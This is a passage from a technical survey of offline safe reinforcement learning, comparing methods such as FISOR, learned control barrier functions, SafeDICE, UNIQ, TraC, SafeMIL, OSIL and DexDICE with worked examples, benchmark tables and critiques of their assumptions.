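$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} \exp\!\big(\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)\big) & \text{if } V_h(s)\le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a)\le 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } V_h(s)\le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a)> 0,\\ \exp\!\big(-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)\big) & \text{if } V_h(s)>0, \end{cases}$$

where $A_r$ is the reward advantage, $A_h = Q_h - V_h$, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how extreme the weights are. In feasible states, the policy pursues reward among the actions that keep it feasible. In infeasible states, it ignores reward and tries to limit the violation. A diffusion model represents the policy, and at each step the robot draws 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest $Q_h$.

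In the two cart recordings, FISOR gives coasting at 2.5 m a weight of zero, but coasting at 3.5 m keeps a nonzero weight. Unlike the segment filter that Haroon and Fleming tested, FISOR can therefore remove only the part of the approach to a collision that starts where it became dangerous, and keep what came before.

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 DSRL tasks with strict cost limits of 10 for SafetyGymnasium and 5 for the other suites. The table gives normalised reward and cost.

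| Suite | BC-All | CPQ | Constrained Decision Transformer | TREBI | FISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium, 9 tasks | 0.35 / 6.05 | 0.02 / 10.58 | 0.50 / 4.31 | 0.28 / 1.36 | 0.30 / 0.35 |
| BulletSafetyGym, 8 tasks | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.32 / 5.28 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.56 / 2.45 | 0.39 / 0.10 |
| MetaDrive, 9 tasks | 0.40 / 3.21 | −0.06 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 1.45 | 0.13 / 3.18 | 0.36 / 0.25 |
| Tasks within the limit | 0 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 26 |

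This was a strong result in early 2024. LSPC and Boundary-to-Region have since achieved twice FISOR's reward on the driving tasks, but their cost budgets were two to eight times as large, which makes the comparison unfair to FISOR. FISOR is designed to avoid all violations, but its cost rounds to zero on only seven of the 26 tasks. On CarPush2, its normalised cost of 0.89 means a cost of about 9 per episode.

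In an ablation, Zheng and colleagues used a cost value instead of the feasibility value to find the feasible set. The cost value marked far too many states as infeasible, and the average reward on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks fell from 0.39 to −0.03. The cost also exceeded the limit on two of the tasks.

The other ablation set the weights in infeasible states to zero, so the policy did not learn from steps recorded there. The cost then exceeded the limit on five of six tasks, rising on CarGoal2 from 0.33 to 5.46. This is direct evidence against withholding dangerous situations from the policy, even when the danger model was trained on them. Since a truly infeasible state leads to a violation whatever the robot does, the benefit of training the policy on these states must come from shortening violations, or from states that FISOR had misclassified as infeasible.

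### Control barrier functions

FISOR builds safety into the policy. A safety filter instead lets any controller propose an action and corrects it only when necessary. Many such filters use a control barrier function $B(x)$, which is zero or positive on a set of safe states and negative outside it. The theory covers systems of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control input. In every state, some available input must satisfy

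$$\dot B(x,u) + \kappa\big(B(x)\big) \ge 0,$$

where $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0)=0$. The barrier may therefore fall while it is large, but it must stop falling by the time it reaches zero. If the system starts inside the set and always obeys this condition, it never leaves. At each moment, the filter finds the input closest to the controller's proposal that satisfies the condition, which is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in real time.

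For the cart, $B = d - v^2/2$ works. If $u$ is the acceleration and $\kappa(B)=B$, the condition becomes $u \le B/v - 1$. At 2 m/s and 5 m from the wall, the cart may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s². At 3 m, it has to brake at 0.5 m/s² or harder, and at 2 m it must brake fully. At 1.5 m, it would have to brake at 1.25 m/s², which is more than its maximum of 1 m/s².

### V-OCBF

Writing such a function by hand requires good knowledge of the dynamics. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn it from recordings with almost the same update as FISOR, but with the signs reversed. If $\ell(x)$ is negative in states that violate the constraint, the training target is

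$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma\min\{\ell(x),\, B(x')\}.$$

The method needs recorded steps, including some violations, and a function $\ell$ that gives the distance from failure, such as the speed limit minus the current speed. The violations are necessary because no target can be negative if every recorded $\ell$ is positive. Nobody has to label whole trajectories. The method also learns a dynamics model, which the filter uses to predict how each input will change $B$.

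In one experiment, a simulated car moves at a constant speed and can avoid a round obstacle only by steering. Because it can't stop, it can't avoid a collision from some states just in front of the obstacle. The data came from 1,500 runs with random steering. In another experiment, a boat must avoid rocks in a current that runs at up to twice the boat's own top speed. In both, V-OCBF filtered the actions of a behaviour clone.

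| Method | Car: safe episodes | Boat: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour clone, no filter | 48.9% | not reported |
| COptiDICE | 68.9% | 87.9% |
| Clone with an earlier learned barrier | 92.5% | 88.4% |
| FISOR | 95.8% | 85.8% |
| Clone with V-OCBF | 98.3% | 97.6% |

With the car's true dynamics in the filter, V-OCBF was safe in 99.5% of episodes, so errors in the learned dynamics model probably explain many of the remaining unsafe episodes. When the learned dynamics were used to train the barrier as well as in the filter, the figure fell to 94.6%. The experiments show that a barrier learned from mixed data works well, but they don't show how much the collisions contribute, because none of the ablations removes them from the data.

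### Conservative barrier functions

A learned barrier can be wrong in unfamiliar states, and a filter may well lead the robot into such states by changing its actions. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, borrow a remedy from Conservative Q-Learning. They train on states labelled safe or unsafe, raising $B$ in safe states and lowering it in unsafe ones. They also sample random actions from each safe state, predict the resulting states, and lower $B$ there. The filter then tends to keep the robot in states like those in the data.

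Tabbara and Sibai's training has no backward update like FISOR's, and labels that record only whether a state is safe now can push $B$ the wrong way. The cart at 1.5 m has touched nothing, so it is labelled "safe" and training pushes $B$ up, although a valid barrier has to be negative there. Other parts of the training smooth $B$, which spreads low scores to neighbouring states, but they don't trace a crash back step by step. This hardly matters in their navigation tasks, because the agent sets its velocity directly and can stop at once, so every state outside the obstacle is feasible.

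Their experiments show how a policy trained only on safe data can work with a danger model that also learns from unsafe data. In a navigation task with camera images, a policy cloned from all the data collided in 36% of runs, and one cloned only from safe trajectories collided in 22%. Adding an ordinary learned barrier reduced these rates to 6% and 16%, respectively, and the conservative barrier reduced both to zero. With the conservative barrier, the policy cloned from safe trajectories reached the goal in 94% of runs, compared with 92% without a barrier. In a simpler version where the agent knows its position, both barriers eliminated collisions.

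On Swimmer, the conservative barrier lowered the average normalised cost of five policies from 1.49 to 0.59 and barely changed the reward, from 0.32 to 0.30. The ordinary barrier raised the cost to 2.34. On Hopper, the conservative barrier lowered the cost from 0.74 to 0.31. One of the five policies still exceeded its budget on both robots. Tabbara and Sibai also ran FISOR on these tasks, and it had almost no cost, but its rewards were only −0.08 on Swimmer and 0.08 on Hopper. The policy cloned from safe trajectories, with the conservative barrier added, had rewards of 0.45 and 0.56 and costs of 0.03 and 0.05.

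### Errors in the estimated boundary

DSRL records costs but not how close each state came to a violation, so Zheng and colleagues set $h$ to −1 in safe states and 25 in violating ones. In theory any positive number would work for violations, but with a discount the choice moves the boundary between feasible and infeasible states. Suppose the cart's controller acts 100 times a second, so that at 1.5 m the crash is 100 steps away. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $h$ set to 1 for a crash, the value at 1.5 m is $-1 + 2\times 0.99^{100}$, or about −0.27, and the cart counts as feasible even though it can't avoid crashing. With $h$ set to 25, the value is about 8.5, and the cart correctly counts as infeasible. Zheng and colleagues chose 25 because FISOR worked best when the average predicted value was near zero. Designers can check this average without running the robot, but it doesn't show whether the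 boundary is in the right place.

A two-valued $h$ also doesn't help choose actions once a violation has begun. If $h$ is at its maximum of 25, every action has a $Q_h$ of 25, so FISOR gives the same weight to leaving a hazard quickly as to staying in it. A graded measure, such as the depth inside the hazard, can separate the two if the worst point is still ahead.

Random outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose braking at 2.5 m usually stops the cart, but sometimes the wheels slip and it crashes. FISOR's $Q_h$ averages over these outcomes. Ignoring the discount, a crash probability of $p$ gives a value of $-(1-p) + 25p$, which is positive once $p$ exceeds 1/26, or about 4%. If a crash were assigned 1 instead of 25, the threshold would be 50%. The value assigned to a violation therefore also determines how much risk FISOR accepts, even though the method has no budget and its stated aim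 is zero violations.

V-OCBF is more likely to overestimate safety because of lucky outcomes, since its barrier doesn't take the action as an input. It uses the same kind of asymmetric error, now favouring the safer outcomes recorded from each state, so it can't separate good choices from lucky results. If a safe outcome is worth 1, a crash is worth −1, and the error is weighted nine to one, a state from which the cart crashes half the time gets a barrier value of 0.8. The value turns negative only when the chance of crashing exceeds 90%.

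Tayal and colleagues recognise this danger and tested several weightings. On the car, safety kept improving as they favoured the best outcomes more strongly. On three DSRL robots, whose data they describe as not strictly deterministic, moving from 9:1 to 99:1 raised the cost for each robot. For Hopper, the cost rose from 0 to 0.27 and the reward fell from 770 to 527. They say they chose 9:1 for their main results, but the 98.3% they report for the car matches their result at 99:1, while their result at 9:1 was 97.7%.

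Actions missing from the data can move the boundary in either direction. If no recording shows the cart braking at 2.5 m, that state looks infeasible, which lowers reward but is safe. The dangerous error occurs when the robot takes an unrecorded action whose risk the network underestimates. FISOR trains two estimates of $Q_h$ and uses the higher one, but then picks the candidate action with the lowest estimate out of 16, which favours actions whose risk is underestimated. V-OCBF avoids unrecorded actions while it learns the barrier, but its filter may choose any input within the robot's limits and relies on the dynamics model to predict the result.

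Treating everything unfamiliar as unsafe also works poorly. When Tabbara and Sibai labelled every state reached by a random action as unsafe, many nearby states received conflicting labels, and the average normalised cost on Swimmer rose from 1.49 without a filter to 6.92 with one.

The formal guarantees assume that most of these errors don't occur. FISOR's proof that its policy stays feasible uses the exact feasibility value. V-OCBF guarantees only that the next step stays in the safe set, and only if the barrier and its derivatives are exact. Tabbara and Sibai offer no formal guarantee, so the evidence for their filter's safety comes from tests. With camera images, they ran each combination of policy and filter 50 times, and zero collisions in 50 runs is consistent with a true collision rate of almost 6%.

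## Using unsafe trajectories as examples of what to avoid

FISOR and the learned barriers require labels showing which recorded states violate the constraint, but designers often have much less information. A car maker may have footage from vehicles that crashed, and a chatbot company may have conversations that users reported, but neither may have a cost for any single step. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) points out that labelling a whole trajectory as bad is easier than defining a cost for every step, particularly in complex fields such as surgical robotics.

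Datasets for this problem usually combine a small set of trajectories labelled undesirable with a much larger unlabelled set of both safe and unsafe trajectories. Neither set records rewards or costs.

Filtering out the labelled trajectories can't solve this problem, because the unlabelled unsafe ones would stay in the mixed set and a policy cloned from it would copy them. The labelled trajectories are the only evidence of which behaviour in the mixed set is unsafe, so they are most useful as examples of what to avoid.

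### SafeDICE

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, treat the problem as a subtraction. Let $d_U(s,a)$ be the share of the mixed set in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, let $d_N(s,a)$ be the same share in the undesirable set, and let $\alpha$ be the fraction of the mixed set that is undesirable. If the undesirable part of the mixed set resembles the labelled examples, the safe part must have the distribution

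$$d_P = \frac{d_U - \alpha\, d_N}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose 30% of the mixed data is undesirable, and a state-action pair has a frequency of 0.05 in the mixed data and 0.10 in the undesirable data. Undesirable behaviour accounts for 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 of the 0.05. The remaining 0.02 comes from the safe 70% of the data, so the pair's frequency in the safe data is 0.02 / 0.70, or about 0.029.

SafeDICE then looks for the closest distribution that some policy could produce, using the same flow condition as COptiDICE. Finally, it clones the mixed set, giving more weight to steps that are more common in this distribution than in the mixed set. Without the flow condition, the pair above would get a weight of 0.029 / 0.05, or about 0.57.

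The result is sensitive to $\alpha$. If the designers guess 20% when the true value is 30%, the pair's estimated frequency rises to 0.0375, and an eighth of the supposedly safe distribution is still undesirable behaviour. If they guess 40%, the estimate falls to 0.017, so the policy learns to avoid an action that the safe demonstrators took fairly often. The estimate is zero at 50% and negative at 60%, where training fails because it uses the logarithm of the estimate.

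The designers can't tune $\alpha$ by running the robot, so Jang and colleagues estimate it as the smallest value of $d_U/d_N$ over all state-action pairs. For the pair above, this ratio is 0.5. But suppose only the undesirable demonstrators take some other action, which makes up 0.10 of the undesirable set and 0.03 of the mixed set. Its ratio is 0.3, the correct share. Jang and colleagues bound the error, and the bound shrinks to zero if the undesirable demonstrators take some action that the safe ones almost never do.

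In practice, a trained classifier estimates the ratios, and the smallest estimate tends to be too low, as with noisy cost estimates. If even one estimate were 0.02, SafeDICE would subtract almost nothing and mostly copy the mixed set. Jang and colleagues reported safer policies than their baselines with no loss of reward, but in later tests by other researchers, SafeDICE often did little better than plain behavior cloning.

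### UNIQ

Instead of subtracting the undesirable behaviour, a method could push the policy away from it. The simplest way would be to maximise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, but Jang and colleagues rejected this because the divergence has no upper limit and training can blow up. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, use a more controlled distance. They look for a reward function $r$ and a policy $\pi$ that together minimise

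$$\mathbb{E}_{d_N}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(s,a)] - H(\pi) + \psi(r).$$

The first two terms favour a reward that is low for undesirable behaviour and high for the policy's own behaviour. The term $H(\pi)$ encourages some randomness in the policy, and $\psi$ regularises the reward.

UNIQ solves this with inverse Q-learning, which starts from a candidate Q-function and works out the reward it implies:

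$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a').$$

UNIQ can therefore search over Q-functions alone until the implied reward is low on undesirable steps. Since $Q$ includes future rewards, it can also assign a low value to an earlier action that leads to undesirable behaviour. UNIQ learns this value function from negative examples, without recorded rewards.

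The undesirable set may be too small to train a Q-function well, so UNIQ trains the Q-function on the mixed set and weights each step by $d_N/d_U$, which is 2 for the pair in the SafeDICE example. It then trains the policy by behavior cloning on the mixed set with weights of $\exp(Q-V)$, which keeps the policy close to recorded actions.

Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ on four navigation tasks. The undesirable demonstrations came from an agent trained to maximise reward without constraints. In the results below, the mixed set had 400 safe trajectories and 1,600 undesirable ones.

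| Task | Clone of the mixed set (reward / cost) | SafeDICE (reward / cost) | UNIQ (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 27.1 / 48.8 | 27.0 / 46.8 | 23.4 / 27.1 |
| Car-Goal | 34.1 / 52.0 | 33.5 / 50.5 | 27.9 / 31.0 |
| Point-Button | 29.2 / 118.7 | 28.8 / 114.6 | 10.3 / 19.1 |
| Car-Button | 21.0 / 191.4 | 21.4 / 198.1 | 5.1 / 65.8 |

UNIQ had by far the lowest cost on all four tasks, but it earned about two-thirds less reward than the clone on Point-Button and three-quarters less on Car-Button. Hoang and colleagues explain that avoiding the undesirable actions left no high-reward options. UNIQ's cost on Point-Goal ranged from 23.5 to 40.6 as they changed the number of safe trajectories, although in theory the quality of the mixed set shouldn't affect its result.

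On two tasks, UNIQ also had a lower cost than a clone trained only on the safe demonstrations. This is some evidence that negative examples can reduce danger more than perfect filtering does, at least for a learner that can only clone.

### TraC

Gong and colleagues developed TraC, a method for datasets that do record rewards and costs. It splits the dataset using only each trajectory's total reward and total cost. The desirable set contains the safe trajectories with the highest rewards. The undesirable set contains all the unsafe trajectories and the safe trajectories with the lowest rewards. A trajectory in which a robot takes a long but safe detour can therefore become a negative example.

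TraC first clones the whole dataset to get a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It then scores each trajectory by how much more likely the new policy is to take the recorded actions:

$$\text{score}(\tau) = \beta \sum_t \gamma^t \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

A logistic function turns the score into a probability that the trajectory is desirable. If the new policy doubles the probability of each of three recorded actions, then with $\beta=1$ and no discount the score is $\log 8$ and the probability is 8/9. If it halves them, the probability is 1/9. Training adjusts the policy so that this classifier gives desirable trajectories a high probability and undesirable ones a low probability.

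TraC could instead have minimised the log-probability of the undesirable actions directly, but log-probability has no lower limit, and minimising it makes training unstable. With the classifier, the loss flattens once the probability is close to zero, so pushing the policy further from those actions barely reduces the loss.

On the 38 DSRL tasks, TraC earned more reward than BC-Safe in every suite.

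| Suite | BC-Safe (reward / cost) | TraC (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.52 |
| MetaDrive | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.55 |

These gains may not come from the negative examples. Boundary-to-Region, which filters out the unsafe trajectories, earned slightly more reward than TraC on the first two suites and much more on the driving tasks.

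An ablation on three tasks is better evidence. Training on both desirable and undesirable trajectories gave the best results. With only the desirable ones, the policy still earned a high reward at a fairly low cost. With only the undesirable ones, it earned very little and sometimes incurred a very high cost, because it had no examples of what to do instead. TraC also depends heavily on its reference policy. When Gong and colleagues skipped the initial cloning, the average reward on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.12, and the cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. Negative examples seem to help correct a policy that already imitates reasonable behaviour, but they don't seem to replace that imitation.

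The case for treating slow, safe trajectories as undesirable is weaker. On AntCircle, the cost was lowest when TraC treated none of them this way. On a driving task, treating more of them this way lowered both the cost and the reward.

### Blame for harmless steps

The main objection to negative examples concerns credit assignment, or working out which steps caused an outcome. Most steps in an unsafe trajectory may be harmless, so a learner that rejects all of them will learn to avoid harmless steps too. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that UNIQ has this limitation, since an undesirable trajectory may contain some good actions.

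Comparing undesirable trajectories with a mixed set solves part of this problem. Suppose again that 30% of the mixed set is undesirable, and consider three kinds of step in the recordings of the robot crossing the room.

| Step | Frequency in the mixed set | Frequency in the undesirable set | Estimated safe frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting off, as in every recording | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fast approach, only in unsafe recordings | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0 |
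| Hitting the obstacle | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0 |

The subtraction doesn't penalize the first step, because safe robots take it just as often. But it penalizes the fast approach as much as the collision. A robot could have approached fast and then turned aside, but no recording shows this, and a label on the whole trajectory can't separate the approach from the crash. With a cost label on every step, CPQ could still have credited the fast approach.

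TraC has a similar problem. For each undesirable trajectory, its loss lowers the log-probability of every recorded action, weighted only by a discount that shrinks over time, so the first action gets the largest weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, that weight is about 1.8 times the weight on the action at a collision 60 steps later. Desirable trajectories can cancel this effect, but only for actions they also contain.

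Blaming the wrong actions usually lowers reward, which may be one reason UNIQ earned so little on the button tasks. It can also be dangerous. The cart that rolled towards a wall braked fully for its last two steps before the crash. If no safe recording includes the cart that close to the wall at that speed, braking there appears only in an undesirable trajectory, and a policy that learned to avoid braking there would hit the wall faster.

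### SafeMIL

Burnwal and colleagues use multiple-instance learning, a technique for data in which labels apply to groups of items, or "bags", rather than to single items. In the standard version, a bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive. In the obvious application to a crash, the recording would be the bag and its steps would be the items. The label would mean only that at least one step was bad, and the learner would have to identify which.

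SafeMIL instead fills its bags with trajectories, which addresses the problem of unlabelled unsafe trajectories in the mixed set. If half of the mixed set is unsafe, comparing one labelled trajectory with one random trajectory from the mixed set will often compare two unsafe ones, which is uninformative. Averages over many trajectories are more reliable. If undesirable trajectories have a cost of about 100 and safe ones about 10, a large bag from the undesirable set will average about 100 and one from the mixed set about 55.

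Burnwal and colleagues justify this by noting that if a fraction $p$ of the mixed set is safe, a bag of $K$ trajectories contains at least one safe trajectory with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Even if only 5% are safe, this probability is 99.9% for their usual bag size of 128. The argument depends on all undesirable trajectories having similar costs. Otherwise, a few extreme trajectories could make the mixed bag more costly despite the safe one.

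A network $\hat c(s,a)$ gives each step an estimated cost between 0 and 1, and the score of a bag $B$ is the average total:

$$S(B) = \frac1K\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t).$$

Training then minimises

$$-\log\frac{\exp S(B_N)}{\exp S(B_N)+\exp S(B_U)},$$

where $B_N$ comes from the undesirable set and $B_U$ from the mixed set. Certified Safety Curation learns from pairs of clips with the same kind of model. In practice, SafeMIL also uses clips, with 5 steps each for tasks that limit speed and 10 for navigation. A clip from an undesirable trajectory may contain nothing bad, but Burnwal and colleagues expect the average over a large bag to remain higher than for the mixed set.

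Finally, SafeMIL clones the mixed set, weighting each trajectory by

$$w(\tau) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

SafeMIL sets $\beta$ to 0.5, so a trajectory with an estimated total cost of 1 gets about 55 times the weight of one with a total of 3. It adds up the estimated costs along each recorded trajectory, but doesn't learn a cost value function or estimate what would follow from a different action.

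For each of six DSRL tasks, Burnwal and colleagues used 50 undesirable trajectories and 200 mixed ones. The table shows the average cost of each policy minus that of a COptiDICE policy trained with the true rewards and costs, so zero means the policy was as safe as COptiDICE. The pairwise baseline, T-REX-WBC, learns a reward by comparing single trajectories and then uses it to weight the cloning.

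| Task | Clone of the mixed set | SafeDICE | T-REX-WBC | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 14.72 | 6.91 | 9.28 | 1.19 |
| Swimmer | 89.79 | 142.58 | 60.43 | 10.16 |
| Ant | 38.51 | 40.96 | 25.68 | 0.86 |
| Point-Circle2 | 83.38 | 65.36 | 4.83 | 39.18 |
| Point-Goal1 | 10.33 | 11.08 | 10.97 | 5.61 |
| Point-Button1 | −10.69 | −11.07 | −15.14 | −10.26 |

SafeMIL was the safest method on four tasks. On the three with speed limits, it exceeded the limits far less often than the plain clone, while its reward stayed within 2 percentage points of the clone's on two tasks and within 5 points on Ant. T-REX-WBC did much better than SafeMIL on Point-Circle2, and SafeMIL was no safer than the clone on Point-Button1.

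Burnwal and colleagues summarise these results as a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best baseline. This figure is hard to interpret because it compares how far each method's cost is from COptiDICE's. On Ant, SafeMIL appears 30 times better than T-REX-WBC. If COptiDICE's cost there were 15, SafeMIL's actual cost would be about 16 and T-REX-WBC's about 41, a factor of only 2.6.

The datasets also made the problem easier. Burnwal and colleagues took trajectories with more than half the maximum reward, labelled those in the top quarter for cost as undesirable and those in the bottom quarter as safe, and left out the rest. The average cost of the undesirable trajectories was 7 to 27 times that of the safe ones. Safe and unsafe trajectories are unlikely to differ so clearly in real recordings.

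### Whether multiple-instance learning finds the bad steps

SafeMIL estimates a cost for every step, but its training loss depends only on total costs. Suppose every crash recording has 20 steps of fast approach and then a collision, and no safe recording has either. If the network gave the collision a cost of 1 and every other step a cost of almost 0, the totals for single trajectories with no discount would differ by about 1, and the loss would be about 0.31. If it also gave each approach step a cost of 1, the totals would differ by about 21 and the loss would be almost zero. Training therefore favours assigning a high cost to the harmless approach steps as well.

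Safe trajectories that include a fast approach would correct this, since counting the approach as unsafe would raise their totals too. But the dataset may not contain such trajectories, and larger bags can't supply them. SafeMIL's bags help separate undesirable trajectories from a contaminated mixed set, but they do little to separate bad steps from harmless ones within a trajectory.

The standard version, with steps as the items in each bag, would at least not reward the network for labeling many steps as bad when one is enough. It still couldn't distinguish a bad approach from a bad collision if the two always occurred together.

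SafeMIL's results fit this account, though they don't prove it. Its largest gains came on tasks with speed limits, where the agent can break the limit on many steps, so spreading the blame does less harm. Its gains were weaker in navigation, where the cost comes from entering particular places. Burnwal and colleagues also found that larger bags made the policy safer on Swimmer, but on Point-Goal1 bags of 1 and 8 worked marginally better than larger ones.

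They also tried weighting each step by $1-\hat c$ instead of weighting whole trajectories, and got similar results on the two tasks they tested. This contrasts with the failures of step weighting that Haroon and Fleming found, but it doesn't directly test credit assignment, because the two kinds of weighting would behave alike if the network marked every step in a bad trajectory as unsafe.

### OSIL

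In 2026, Burnwal and colleagues followed SafeMIL with *OSIL*, which turns inferred costs into a cost value and allows trajectories of any cost in the mixed set. For the same six tasks, the mixed set contained every DSRL trajectory with more than half the maximum reward. The undesirable set contained 50 trajectories drawn at random from the 30% of these with the highest cost.

OSIL learns its step costs from pairs of 5-step clips, one from each set. The training label always gives the undesirable clip the higher cost, which will sometimes be wrong. A second, contrastive loss trains the network to represent steps from the same clip more similarly than steps from different clips. Removing this loss raised the cost on every task except Swimmer. The loss probably helps by raising the estimated cost of steps near a violation, so the network recognises danger early. It may also raise the estimated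 cost of nearby steps that are harmless.

OSIL then trains a cost value on the mixed set by temporal-difference learning, with the inferred costs in place of recorded ones. There is no reward to learn from, so it relies on the assumption that the mixed set already earns a high reward, and stays close to it by cloning. The policy minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big].$$

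The first term is plain behaviour cloning, and the second penalises actions with a high cost value. The cloning term weights all trajectories in the mixed set equally, however unsafe they are, so only the cost value steers the policy away from danger.

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how much more dangerous the policy's actions look than the recorded ones. It rises to about 2.7 times its base level if their estimated cost is higher by 1, and falls to about 0.37 times that level if it is lower by 1. This rule doesn't include a budget, so OSIL, like LSPC, can't take advantage of a larger one.

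OSIL's average safety score over the six tasks was nearly 2.8 times better than the best baseline's. The baselines were plain behavior cloning, behavior cloning weighted by a classifier, a method based on pairwise preferences, and SafeDICE. SafeMIL was not among them, so it is unclear whether learning a cost value improves on weighting trajectories.

SafeDICE again performed much like the clone on most tasks. The *OSIL* paper suggests that SafeDICE fails because it assumes the mixed data contains only low-cost and high-cost behaviour. That can't be the whole explanation, since SafeDICE also did poorly in the tests of UNIQ and SafeMIL, where the mixed sets did contain only those two kinds of behaviour.

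The best evidence on how well OSIL identifies unsafe steps comes from an experiment that replaced its inferred costs with the true ones. This made almost no difference on the three tasks with speed limits, but it gave a better policy on Point-Circle2. On Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1, the inferred costs also produced a low-cost policy, but it earned less reward, as one would expect if the inferred costs penalised harmless steps. On these two tasks and on Swimmer, the total inferred costs of trajectories also only partly matched the true totals. However, the paper compares costs for whole trajectories, so it doesn't show which steps OSIL penalised.

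OSIL tolerates some labelling mistakes. On Point-Circle2, it still beat the baselines when 20% of the trajectories labelled undesirable were random ones from the mixed set, although its performance declined as that share rose.

When the labelled set of undesirable trajectories was broadened to include those with low reward, and the mixed set covered all levels of reward, none of the methods learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks tested. A robot can earn a low reward by standing still, circling or going the wrong way, and 50 examples can't cover all of these as well as the dangerous behaviour. TraC can treat slow trajectories as undesirable because it has the reward and cost of every trajectory, and a large set of desirable ones for contrast.

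### Dangers that the negative examples don't show

A method that learns what to avoid from examples may fail to avoid undesirable behaviour missing from them, a limitation the *OSIL* paper acknowledges for its own agent. For example, if all the labelled crashes involve the left side of an obstacle, little in the data would lead OSIL to assign a high cost to the right side. Reducing the number of undesirable trajectories on Point-Circle2 from 50 to 5 gradually made OSIL's policy less safe.

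Cloning gives some protection, because a policy that stays close to the data will rarely do something that no recording shows. It gives much less protection against dangerous behaviour that is common in the mixed set but absent from the labelled examples. The policy copies such behaviour, and its learned cost may even be low, because training lowers the estimated cost of behaviour typical of the mixed set.

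Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, reverse the labels to avoid this problem. They argue that inferring costs from demonstrations is ill-posed, because many different cost functions fit the same demonstrations. Their designers collect one set of safe demonstrations and another set that performs well but may be unsafe. The policy imitates the second set as closely as it can, but may take only actions that also occur in the first:

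$$\min_\pi D_{\text{KL}}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_{\text{perf}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{supp}(d_\pi)\subseteq\operatorname{supp}(d_{\text{safe}}).$$

Here, $\operatorname{supp}$ is the set of state-action pairs with a frequency above zero. The policy may take an action much more often than the safe demonstrators do, even if they take it only 1% of the time. It may not take a dangerous action that they never take, even if nobody labelled that action.

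DexDICE still can't recover a harmless action that appears only in unsafe recordings. It can't use the fast approach to the obstacle unless some safe demonstrator also approached fast. The method also has to estimate the boundary of safe behaviour, so Seo and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the safe demonstrations from a larger unlabelled set. In their experiments, that set includes the demonstrations that may be unsafe, and the classifier worked better than estimating the boundary from safe demonstrations alone.

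## How selecting safe outcomes biases the learned value

DexDICE relies on safe and unsafe demonstrators taking different actions. Often they take the same action, and luck determines whether the outcome is safe. Filtering by outcome then removes the recordings in which the action ended unsafely, so a value function trained on the rest overestimates the action's value.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. The short route crosses a wet ledge. The robot gets across with probability 0.8 and earns 10. Otherwise it slips off, which violates the constraint and earns nothing. The long route is always safe and earns 9. The designers have 50 recordings of each route, and ten of the short-route recordings end in a fall.

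Over all the recordings, the short route earned an average of 8 and the long route 9. If the designers delete the ten falls, only the 40 short trips that earned 10 remain, so the short route looks better than the long one. The table compares a greedy learner, which always takes the route with the higher estimated value, with a clone, which takes each route with the same frequency as in its training data.

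| Learner | Training data | Estimated values (short / long) | Takes the short route | Violates | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | all 100 | 8 / 9 | never | 0% | 9 |
| Greedy | 90 safe | 10 / 9 | always | 20% | 8 |
| Clone | all 100 | none | 50% | 10% | 8.5 |
| Clone | 90 safe | none | 44.4% | 8.9% | 8.56 |

The greedy learner trained only on safe recordings falls twice as often as the demonstrators did and earns the least. The clone of the same 90 recordings is slightly safer than the demonstrators. More data wouldn't correct the greedy learner, since even a million recordings in the same proportions would give the same estimates. Pessimism wouldn't correct it either, because 40 recordings support the short route. Actions absent from the data are a separate problem.

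### The filtered transition law

Under a hard constraint, a recording survives the filter only if it contains no violation at all. Let $h(s')$ be the probability that the behaviour policy stays safe from state $s'$ until the end of the episode, with $h=0$ if $s'$ itself violates the constraint. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each next state among the surviving recordings:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(s'\mid s,a) = \frac{P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')}{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[h(x)]}.$$

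On the ledge, $h$ is 1 on the far side and 0 at the bottom. A crossing that actually succeeds with probability 0.8 therefore succeeds with probability 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 in the filtered data, so the learner fits values as if crossing never failed.

To see what this does to a value, fix an estimate $V$ of the next state's value and compare the average training target under the two laws. The difference is

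$$\gamma\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[hV]}{\mathbb{E}[h]} - \mathbb{E}[V]\right) = \gamma\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h,V)}{\mathbb{E}[h]},$$

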